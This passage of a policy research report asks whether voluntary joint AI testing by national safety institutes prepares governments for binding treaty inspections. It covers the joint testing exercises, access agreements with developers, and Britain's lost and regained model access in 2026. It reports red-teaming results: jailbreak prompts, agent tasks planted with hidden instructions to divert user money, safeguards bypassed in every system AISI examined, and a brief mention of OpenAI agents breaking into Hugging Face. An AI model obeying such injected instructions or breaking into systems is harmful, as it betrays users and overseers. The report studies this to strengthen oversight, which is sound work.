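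WANO's reforms might have reduced the demand for compulsory IAEA reviews. Its members voted on the reforms about six weeks after governments adopted the weak plan, but WANO had set up a commission in March to prepare them, so governments could have expected them. Still, neither Hibbs nor the news reports from 2011 and 2015 mention any government citing WANO as a reason to refuse compulsory reviews.

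### Comparing the historical cases

The table compares these cases with the aviation, maritime, European military and chemical weapons schemes and with the seismologists' work on a nuclear test ban. The columns on consent and publication describe the voluntary stage.

| Case | Consent needed for each visit? | Results public? | Main powers took part? | Shock? | Treaty duty or mandate already in place? | Outcome |
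|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation audits | Yes | No | Unclear; fewer than half of members volunteered | No single event | Yes | Compulsory from 1999 |
| Maritime audits | Yes | Little | Unclear; 67 states volunteered | Oil spills, long before the mandate | Yes | Compulsory from 2016 |
| Military exercises in Europe | Yes | No regular reports | Yes | Crises in Afghanistan and Poland, then a new Soviet leader | Political commitment only | Inspections on request from 1987, at first without legal force |
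| Chemical plant trials | Yes | Reports to negotiators | Yes | Chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war | Treaty talks under way | Compulsory from 1997 |
| Test-ban seismology | No visits | Reports to negotiators | Yes, including China | None evident | Only in its last years | Monitoring works, but the treaty is not in force |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Partly | Yes | Secret Soviet programme, anthrax letters | Yes | Still voluntary |
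| IAEA plant reviews | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Fukushima | Yes, but only general principles | Still voluntary |
| WANO reviews | No, once a company joins | No | Yes, every operator | Chernobyl, Fukushima | No | Compulsory for members, but not in law |

None of these conditions neatly separates the schemes that became binding from those that did not. Fukushima was a bigger shock than any that preceded the aviation or maritime mandates, yet the IAEA's plant reviews stayed voluntary. A treaty duty seems to help, since aviation and maritime audits both had one, but the Biological Weapons Convention had a ban and a negotiating mandate and still failed to gain inspectors. Aviation audits also became binding without early publication of their results.

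The positions of the most powerful states fit the outcomes better. The United States pressed other countries on aviation safety, held out for strong inspections of military exercises and proposed challenge inspections for chemical weapons. It opposed the binding scheme for biological weapons and both of the main proposals for nuclear plants. But a binding scheme nearly always needs the support of powerful states, so their support explains little unless we know why they gave it.

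Two further conditions seem to matter. One is whether inspectors could plausibly find what they were looking for. The United States accepted that they could at chemical plants but denied that they could at biological laboratories. The other is how much of the burden the leading powers expected to bear. An audit of a government's aviation or maritime administration is a fairly light burden, whereas the United States had a large biodefence programme to protect and many old reactors to refit. The Soviet Union is an exception, because it accepted the 1986 inspections despite the heavy burden.

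For AI, the first condition looks moderately favourable if a treaty limits training in large data centres. The second looks worse, because the United States and China have the leading developers and would bear most of the burden of inspection. The Network could help with the first by improving tests, but these cases offer no evidence that running a voluntary scheme makes a powerful state more willing to accept the burden of a binding one.

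These lessons are tentative. Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of five or six conditions, and someone who already knows the outcomes can usually find a condition that fits them. The cases are also not independent, since negotiators modelled the biological protocol on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the maritime scheme may have followed the example of aviation.

The choice of cases is also a problem, because all of them are well-known schemes that either became binding or faced a prominent attempt to make them so. They exclude voluntary schemes that faded away without such an attempt, which probably makes conversion look more common than it is. They also exclude binding inspections that governments agreed on without a voluntary stage, so one cannot tell from these cases whether a voluntary stage raises or lowers the chance of a binding scheme.

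## What the AI evaluators' network has produced

Supporters expect the Network to give a future inspectorate methods, staff and some trust between governments. By November 2026, its members had published three joint testing exercises, all between November 2024 and July 2025, and one guidance document. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercise, although pairs of members have continued to test together. For instance, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed up the last exercise with a study of how AI agents leak private data during ordinary use.

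### The joint tests

| Exercise | Lead institutes | Models tested | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, a multilingual test | 14 in the multilingual test |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan for languages, Britain for cyber | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with only Mistral Large for cyber | Harmful requests of five kinds, hacking tasks | 10 for harmful requests |
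| July 2025 | Singapore for data leaks and fraud, Britain for cyber | Two unnamed models in each half | Tasks for AI agents | 9 for data leaks and fraud |

The pilot shows most clearly how far institutes' results can differ when they test the same model. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), American, British and Singaporean teams each gave Llama a set of primary-school maths problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British test and 89.9% in the Singaporean test. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the differences to how their programs extracted the model's final answer and how much reasoning they allowed. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

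The gap was wider on the reading test, where the model scored 82.7 for the American team, 77.5 for Singapore's and 73.3 for Britain's. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two gave it basic ones. No team had made a mistake this time, but if a treaty had banned models that score above 80 on this test, the American team would have found a violation and the other two would not.

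Allies can sort out such a difference in a weekly meeting, as these teams did. Under a treaty, though, a state would want inspectors to give its own models plain instructions and few attempts, and its rivals would want the opposite. Through the pilot, the teams identified many of the settings that negotiators would have to fix, including the exact version of the model and how much the tester has compressed it to save memory. They also came to discuss registering their methods before a test and agreeing on how to report negative results.

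The members applied some of these lessons in February 2025. They agreed in advance on how to prompt the model in the cyber tests, which made reviewing the results faster, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Britain ran these tests, which included a set of problems that France had built for its own use.

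The rest of the exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages. Another AI model judged the answers, and then speakers of each language did. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%, and that most languages scored slightly below English.

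The human and automated verdicts differed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. The most common reason was that the automated judge often missed harmful information when the tested model had opened with a warning. An inspectorate that relied on automated scoring would therefore overlook some violations, and more in some languages than in others.

The July 2025 exercise moved on to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of just answering questions. In Singapore's half, each agent faced 156 tasks per language. Some were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that one model passed about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%.

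These pass rates are rough, since with 156 tasks and a single run, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The rates also don't separate danger from incompetence, because an agent could fail an innocent task by refusing it or by being unable to work the tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks ended in that kind of technical failure. A treaty body would need to separate the two, because an incompetent agent may become dangerous when its developer improves it.

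Agents also proved harder to judge than chatbots. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts the average disagreement with human reviewers at about 23% for one automated judge and 28% for the other. One task required an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the automated judges classed it as benign.

In the British-led half, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office gave two models sets of hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each task, and then varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text a model could process per attempt made almost no difference, but the number of attempts mattered more. On the easier set of 79 tasks, one model solved 49% of the tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so on 57%. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task each time, it has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts.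 A rule against models that "can" carry out some attack would therefore have to specify the number of attempts.

The published results contain a small error. UK AISI's summary names Model F as the one that became less accurate when testers made its output more random, but the full report by Seah and colleagues attributes that result to Model E. This is harmless in a study of methods, but if it happened in a compliance report, the blame would fall on the wrong developer.

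### One institute's results or several

After the pilot, the members made their tests easier to compare partly by letting the lead institutes run most of them. Adan and colleagues reviewed every member's role in all three exercises and found that the leads always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia also ran its own tests in both later exercises, as did France, South Korea and the EU AI Office in the third. The 2026 study found no documented case of Kenya or Canada running a model.

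This was a sensible way to save effort, but it left the other members less able to check the leads' work. If one institute runs a test and nine others comment on the output, an error in the set-up can affect all of their conclusions. The scoring error in the pilot was caught because three teams had run the same problems separately. The joint British and American tests of unreleased models offered only a partial check of this kind. NIST describes the work on OpenAI's o1 as "separate but complementary tests", and MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) uses the same phrase for the work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

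A verification body could adopt, with few changes, the network's procedures for running tests, keeping logs and finding the source of a disagreement. It would have to replace most of the test questions, because they came from public collections and a developer could train a model to pass them. It would also need several institutes to repeat any test that might lead to an accusation.

### The guidance document

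The Network published its first best-practice document in July 2026 under its initials, NAAIMES. NAAIMES (2026) wrote it for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test AI models, and presented their work as supporting "trusted adoption of advanced AI". According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guidance covers automated tests, in which no person directly scores each answer.

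The AI Security Institute lists four subjects:

1. Deciding what an evaluation is for and choosing tests to match.
2. Keeping evaluations comparable, both in how the model produces its answers and in how the evaluator scores them.
3. Drawing out a model's full ability through repeated attempts to improve its performance.
4. Running the tests, keeping logs and fixing common faults.

The second and third subjects deal with the problems that separated the three teams in the pilot, so the guidance seems to build on what the members learned together. But it also builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, and some of its advice might have spread without the Network.

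None of the four subjects covers checking that a tested model is the one its developer uses, measuring the computing power used to train it, or looking for undeclared models. Third-party evaluators working for a willing client rarely need to do these things, but inspectors would.

The members have been open about what they haven't settled. In February 2026, after the members met in San Diego, the AI Security Institute reported that they still disagreed on how flexible a template for test reports should be. They agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems, meaning a model together with its tools and safeguards, but not on how to do it. They also hadn't settled how much evaluators should disclose about their tests.

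Several institutes have since published their own views. Singapore's institute proposes testing whole systems in realistic environments and scoring them with a mix of automated and human methods. France's institute recommends deciding first which decision a test should inform and what result would change it, then starting with light tests and going deeper only if they show something. That is good advice for an evaluator with little time, but an inspectorate could not follow it fully, because a state that knew inspectors would stop after a clean first test would only have to hide a violation from that test.

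The Network plans to work on agents next. Its first guidance came about 20 months after its launch, and by then the members had moved their joint testing from chatbots to agents. A treaty that named specific tests could fall behind in the same way unless a technical committee could update the tests without the treaty being ratified again.

### Shared software

Inspect, the AI Security Institute's free software for running and scoring tests, may be the most widely used product of any member. It gives evaluators a common format for what a model receives, which tools it uses and what it answers, so another team can rerun a test or read its logs. In the pilot, the Network compared Inspect with Moonshot, a similar open-source toolkit that Singapore has used in its exercises. Britain ran its cyber tests in Inspect the following February. For the exercise on agents, it proposed code that would translate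 other models' messages and tool calls into Inspect's format.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that by November 2026 several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, used Inspect. They see it as a possible standard for the whole industry. Because Inspect is free to download, much of this spread would probably have happened even if the national evaluators had never formed the Network. The joint exercises may have sped it up by giving institutes a reason to make their tools compatible.

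The United States took no part in the July 2025 exercise, but the cyber teams used a version of the hacking tests that the US government's CAISI had built. Members can evidently reuse one another's tools even when political interest in joint testing weakens.

A treaty body could adopt Inspect for model audits with little change. It should probably not rely on Inspect alone, since a fault in shared software would give every inspector the same wrong result. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) warns of a similar "monoculture" if institutes share so much that they stop checking one another's methods. It also suggests that an institute might find it harder to correct a strategy once several others have adopted it, which is a technical form of entrenchment.

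### The people

The exercises gave a fair number of people practice in working across borders. Vij and colleagues credit 46 contributors to the multilingual tests, and Seah and colleagues credit 70 to the tests of agents. Thirty-three names appear on both lists, so nearly three-quarters of the first group came back for the next exercise about five months later. The credits don't show how much time anyone spent or who has left since. Still, the members kept enough of the same people to learn from one exercise to the next. For instance, they went from one automated judge in February 2025 to two in July, when they also kept the judges' verdicts off the main scoring sheet to avoid influencing the human reviewers.

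The contributors did not all gain the same experience. In February 2025, Kenyan staff scored and analysed answers in Kiswahili. By July they had written ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them, but Singapore ran those tasks and set the scoring rules. Adan and colleagues found that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing power of its own. Canada did much the same work as Kenya, so national income can't fully explain how the work was divided. The published records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

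This affects how many inspectors the Network could supply. A treaty body needs people from many countries who can run a contested test themselves, partly because a government under suspicion will object to inspectors from its rivals. Only some members' staff have had that practice within the Network. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. That would be a fairly cheap way to train more inspectors.

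The AI Security Institute pays less than the private sector, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing excellent technical staff into government. They warn it not to overstretch those staff. An international inspectorate would have to recruit from the same small group and would probably face the same pay gap. If it hired many evaluators from the national institutes, it would weaken the bodies it relied on for help.

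Britain has often helped other countries set up their institutes. In the pilot, technical staff met weekly and debugged one another's code. This is real cooperation, but it falls short of the staff exchanges that The Future Society recommended.

The EU may have gained the most from this practice where binding rules are concerned. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that its AI Office was one of the three members that ran the cyber tests on agents. Staff who took part could use what they learned in a body that already has legal powers. This modestly supports the idea that voluntary testing prepares people for binding work, but the EU had passed the AI Act before the Network existed.

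The exercises trained people to translate prompts, build simulated tools, read logs and analyse scores, but not to monitor chips and data centres. A treaty that limits computing power would therefore need other staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest verification as one of the research programmes AISI could develop with ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research. Two years after the Network's launch, they were still arguing for British investment in verification.

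### What members can tell one another

The joint exercises required little trust because anyone can download the models tested (Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2), and most of the test questions were public. France's cyber test problems were an exception, since France had built them for its own use and had to let Britain run them.

The Network's mission statement leaves members to decide what to share. Thurnherr proposed that the British and American institutes decide by asking whether the information is a company's property and whether a leak could help someone build a stronger model or misuse an existing one.

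| Thurnherr's advice | Examples | What an inspectorate could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Testing standards, software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute | Agree on procedures |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, early research, test results once a model is public | Check another institute's conclusions |
| Do not share with the Network by default | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Enforce a limit before a developer releases a model |

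This is one researcher's 2025 proposal, not the Network's policy, but the published exercises fit it well. Members have shared a great deal of information from the first row and some from the second. A treaty that required checks before release would depend on information from the third, which Thurnherr thought was safer to share between two close allies than among ten governments.

One reason was the risk that companies would stop cooperating, which Adan, Guest and Araujo had also raised. Thurnherr expected good relations with companies to matter less if the British and American institutes gained the power to compel access. The voluntary arrangement may therefore be limiting the sharing that would best prepare governments for inspections, and a national law might do more to increase it than further meetings of the Network. Concerns about espionage and misuse would remain even with such a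 law.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the country's industry ministry (ISED), Canada's institute calls for evaluators to report enough for others to understand and trust their results. It would still withhold sensitive questions about weapons or cyber attacks, as well as successful jailbreaks, to prevent misuse and to keep developers from training on them. A treaty body would find it harder to withhold such material, because a state accused of a violation would demand to see the evidence.

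### Trust between friends

Most members were already partners before they joined, and their record since then does not show steadily growing trust. The United States helped lead the pilot but did not take part in the third exercise, although it remained a member and continued to test models with Britain. Their partnership was the Network's strongest and had involved years of close technical work, but in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute. The institute regained access after 17 days.

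The network's members have tested AI in Chinese without any Chinese institute taking part. Australia reran the Mandarin tests in February 2025 to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. Canada's institute translated the Cantonese questions for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. This made some questions useless, including one about copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. If two friendly jurisdictions can disagree about whether a request is harmful, the United States and China would surely disagree about many more requests.

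None of the exercises lists a Chinese participant. AISI and CAISI could test Chinese models without help from a Chinese evaluator, so those tests built no relationship with anyone in Beijing. Meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, build personal ties, but participants do not run tests together on behalf of their governments.

Unlike the seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban, the Network's members have not been able to find out whether rivals would send usable data on time and agree on what it meant. NIST's stated aim of countering authoritarian influence also makes the Network less likely to invite China.

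A Chinese institute and an American one could both repeat the pilot without revealing any secrets, because it used a public model and public tests. Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested in 2024 that Chinese researchers be admitted as associates or observers, which would be one way to arrange this. The two teams would probably get different scores at first, as the American, British and Singaporean teams did. It would be useful to see whether they could then compare logs and agree on why their scores differed.

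## Who decides which models the evaluators may test

Evaluators have to negotiate access to unreleased models, unlike the open models used in the Network's joint exercises. If sceptics are right about entrenchment, the terms of access should have become harder to change since 2024, with new agreements copying old ones and evaluators no longer asking for more. Later agreements did copy earlier ones. But in September 2026 the American government changed the terms for British testers by making a request to two companies, and it withdrew the request within weeks.

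### What the agreements cover

The August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered access to models, joint research on risks, and feedback to the companies on possible safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The American institute planned to prepare that feedback with its British counterpart, which had more experience at the time. SC Media reported that British testers had already examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and had shared the result with the Americans.

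CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and President Trump's AI plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the partnerships now "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). After CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted every major American developer as a participant. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems, according to NIST, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part.

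In August 2026, the White House finished a separate voluntary framework for reviewing new models, which a June executive order had called for. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government asks developers for access up to 30 days before release but keeps the framework confidential. Neither side has to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place.

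The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued to see the framework. The government first released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they showed very little of the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* later reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with the group.

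| Term | Memoranda of August 2024 | CAISI agreements in 2026 | White House framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Any developer of the most advanced models that agrees |
| When the government gets a model | Before and after release | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release |
| What it gets | Major new models | Models, often with reduced or no safeguards | Confidential |
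| Who may publish | Not announced | Not announced | Neither side has a duty to publish |
| Who may withdraw | Not announced, but the memoranda have no legal force | Not announced | Developers can decline to take part |

The rights to publish and to withdraw would matter a great deal to an inspectorate. NIST's announcements leave out both, so outsiders can't tell whether renegotiation strengthened or weakened CAISI's position.

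The growth from two developers to five somewhat supports the entrenchment claim. However, CAISI cannot compel anyone to hand over a model, so it could offer only voluntary agreements. It might well have signed the same agreements in 2026 even without the 2024 ones.

### How Britain lost access and regained it

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a cybersecurity model with relaxed safeguards, for a limited group of approved partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations had received the model for testing but AISI had not. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. British officials worried that American companies were becoming protectionist.

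At first, the decision seemed to be Anthropic's. When an opposition leader raised it in Parliament on 9 September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safe, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. His reply left open who had made the decision and why.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. In it, he relayed Anthropic's explanation that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, The Indian Express later reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. De Zoete also defended the voluntary system. Mint quotes him crediting AISI's "trusted relationships" with giving it access to a range of models, and he noted that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

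Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic had written in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to expand access. Business Standard reported that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, though other officials played down its importance.

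On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Rozen, writing for Reuters, called the reversal a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. The next day, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The episode is usually said to have lasted 17 days, counted from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for longer, because Anthropic had launched it 40 days before the Telegraph's report. Narayan named only Gemini, so it is also unclear whether AISI then received Mythos 5.1.

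The Network seems to have played no part in restoring access. According to NDTV Profit, the Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Britain coordinates the Network and has the best-funded evaluator in the world, yet it had to regain access through its own contacts in Washington and the industry. Reports of the reversal mention permission only for Britain, so the Network's other members may have gained nothing from it.

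### The developer's government also has to agree

AISI negotiates access to models with developers, but in September 2026 the developers' agreement was not enough to secure it. OpenAI and Anthropic had both let AISI test earlier models, but the American government could interrupt that cooperation without changing any law.

Anthropic had strong reasons to comply with a request from its own government. In June, the United States had temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. By July, the administration was deciding which organisations could use restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a CNBC report described in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated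 it a supply chain risk in March after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons.

In this case, pressure from one government led a company to offer less to another, whereas in Segerson and Miceli's model a government's threat makes a company offer more. A developer's consent to foreign testing may therefore depend on how much it fears officials at home.

Anthropic seems to have withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI because of American policy, rather than to punish it for publishing an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" in tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic kept the model from every organisation outside the United States, and the White House request applied to OpenAI as well.

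The stated reason for the request is fairly sensible. A model that is good at finding security flaws could help an attacker who stole it, so a government would want to repair its own systems before more people received the model. But the delay could have made British pre-deployment testing nearly useless. If a developer handed over a model 30 days before release and the American review took 20, AISI would have ten days, perhaps enough for its automated tests but not for the week or two of manual probing that may follow. If the review took all 30 days, AISI would first see the model on the day of its release.

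The same reason would apply much more strongly to inspectors from a rival country. If the United States hesitated to share a cyber model with Britain, it would hardly give one to a team that included Chinese officials unless a treaty limited what they could copy and when they could see it. The Stockholm Document dealt with a similar problem by letting states keep inspectors away from sensitive sites but requiring states to answer inspection requests within 24 hours, whereas AISI had no right to a reply.

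Nuclear inspectors get access from states, which must make the plants on their territory comply. AI evaluators have started with companies instead, and those companies' governments remain free to object no matter how many companies sign agreements.

The episode is mixed evidence for the entrenchment claim. The existing terms were evidently easy to change, so they would be a weak obstacle to negotiators who wanted different ones. But the United States might want a treaty to preserve its right to test American models first, and the official who described that as standing policy has given future negotiators a precedent, though the reversal weakens it.

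### Tests that need nobody's permission

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Evaluators can then test the model without consent from the developer or its government. CAISI has tested several Chinese models this way and published unfavorable findings about them.

CAISI's first published evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, compared three of the Chinese company's models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to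 divert them from their task.

CAISI's 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro was closer to verification, because it compared a developer's claims with an independent measurement. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) explains the procedure:

1. CAISI chose its set of benchmarks before seeing the results.
2. It ran the model on cloud hardware with the settings DeepSeek recommended.
3. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores, to rule out errors in its set-up.
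4. It added tests that were not public, so the developer could not easily have trained the model on them.

The model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, according to DeepSeek's figures, but CAISI estimated the gap at about eight months. The model scored 90% on a well-known public science test, compared with 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It scored 44% on CAISI's private programming test, while Opus scored 60%.

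This doesn't show that DeepSeek lied, since a company can get a flattering result by choosing which tests to report. But an inspectorate could use much the same procedure to check a state's declaration about a model's abilities.

CAISI also evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared 22 days after that model's release. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes reported on their joint test on 23 July, seven days after the release.

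The testers had less freedom with Kimi K3 because they worked before its weights were due to be released. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mentions no agreement with Moonshot and says that the way the model was hosted limited the testers to a selection of cyber tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models. They still found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. By contrast, they had versions of the leading closed American models with the safeguards switched off, presumably because the developers cooperated.

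Evaluators still get deeper and earlier access when the developer consents. An evaluator that relies on published weights cannot test a model before its release, and it depends on the developer choosing to publish them. A Chinese company that kept its weights private would be much harder to test, and a state that was hiding a model would not release it.

Testing without a developer's consent also doesn't make an evaluator independent of its own government. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the government didn't release the results for months. The official blamed indecision among the Commerce Department's leaders. In September, CAISI published an evaluation that included R1, and commerce secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof that "American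 AI dominates".

The Trump administration's AI plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. NIST says CAISI's duties also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. China would therefore have good reason to reject CAISI as an impartial inspector, even if its tests are sound.

### Adverse findings about willing developers

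CAISI treated American developers differently. On 25 September 2025, five days before it published the DeepSeek results, NIST reported that CAISI had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, in partnership with AISI, to find security problems in their systems. It referred readers to the companies' blog posts, which described the improvements they had made. Users of those systems could therefore read about the weaknesses from the companies, rather than from a government as DeepSeek's users did.

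The need for consent could explain why CAISI treated willing developers more gently, but a wish to promote American companies could explain it equally well, because the willing developers were American and the others were Chinese. There was also a practical reason to let a cooperating company fix a flaw before anyone described it.

AISI is a better test because it has no national champion to protect among the American developers and depends on their consent. It has published adverse findings anyway, including on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The Astra report came out the same month the White House request became public.

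The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises two years of tests, up to December 2025, in which AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it examined. The safeguards had improved, though, and the time testers needed to find a general way around them rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

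AISI warned Burnham in a November 2026 letter that current safety techniques had "significant limitations". It saw no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

Consent has not prevented AISI from publishing bad news, but it could still affect which bad news AISI publishes. Because AISI publishes selectively, outsiders can't compare its public findings with what it told the developers. No report about Mythos 5.1 or the White House request suggests that a developer rewrote AISI's conclusions, but this is weak evidence because negotiated wording changes would rarely become public.

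### A model for others, or a stopgap

Developers' negotiations with private evaluators give a rare view of how they bargain over publication. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, reported that both companies were still seeking strict control over those publications on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival.

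By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before could reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

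These are private contracts, and AISI or CAISI may have secured better terms. Still, the contracts suggest that outside testing now usually requires the developer's consent, and that developers choose both the evaluator and the model. The definition of confidential information is the most worrying part for a future inspectorate. One person who had dealt with the companies told Reuters that information they consider confidential can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks. If developers get used to deciding what is confidential, they will probably ask for the same right in a treaty.

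But the arrangement has many critics. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, praised AISI for publishing its tests of Mythos Preview so quickly but pointed out that Britain had no enforcement powers. In a September 2026 letter, Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and whether he was considering legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In October, another committee questioned four developers about how they worked with AISI, then heard from AISI (UK Parliament, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

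People who rely on the arrangement are more loyal to it. De Zoete defended AISI's relationships with developers in the same month that AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the restored access would last, he said that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was very confident AISI could test the latest models. He admitted that the access was insecure but did not call the system inadequate. An evaluator may also have to be polite in public about companies that can refuse it access, so these statements are poor evidence of what its staff would choose.

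Access by consent has probably spread more because evaluators lacked alternatives than because of a settled belief that developers should be able to refuse. The EU gave its AI Office a legal right of access even though voluntary testing was already under way elsewhere. Evaluators without such a right have kept relying on consent, and their governments have kept offering developers similar terms.

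At the end of November 2026, Burnham proposed a more ambitious aim but kept the old method. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles he wants governments to agree on, including that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. In the meantime, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help evaluating their models. The published principles leave open whether a developer, or its government, could refuse the check.

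## Whether governments with evaluators have delayed binding rules

If voluntary testing displaces binding rules, we would expect some governments to have cited their evaluators' work as a reason for dropping a bill or not writing one. A minister's response to a call for a law that only describes voluntary tests is weaker evidence, because the minister may just be avoiding the question.

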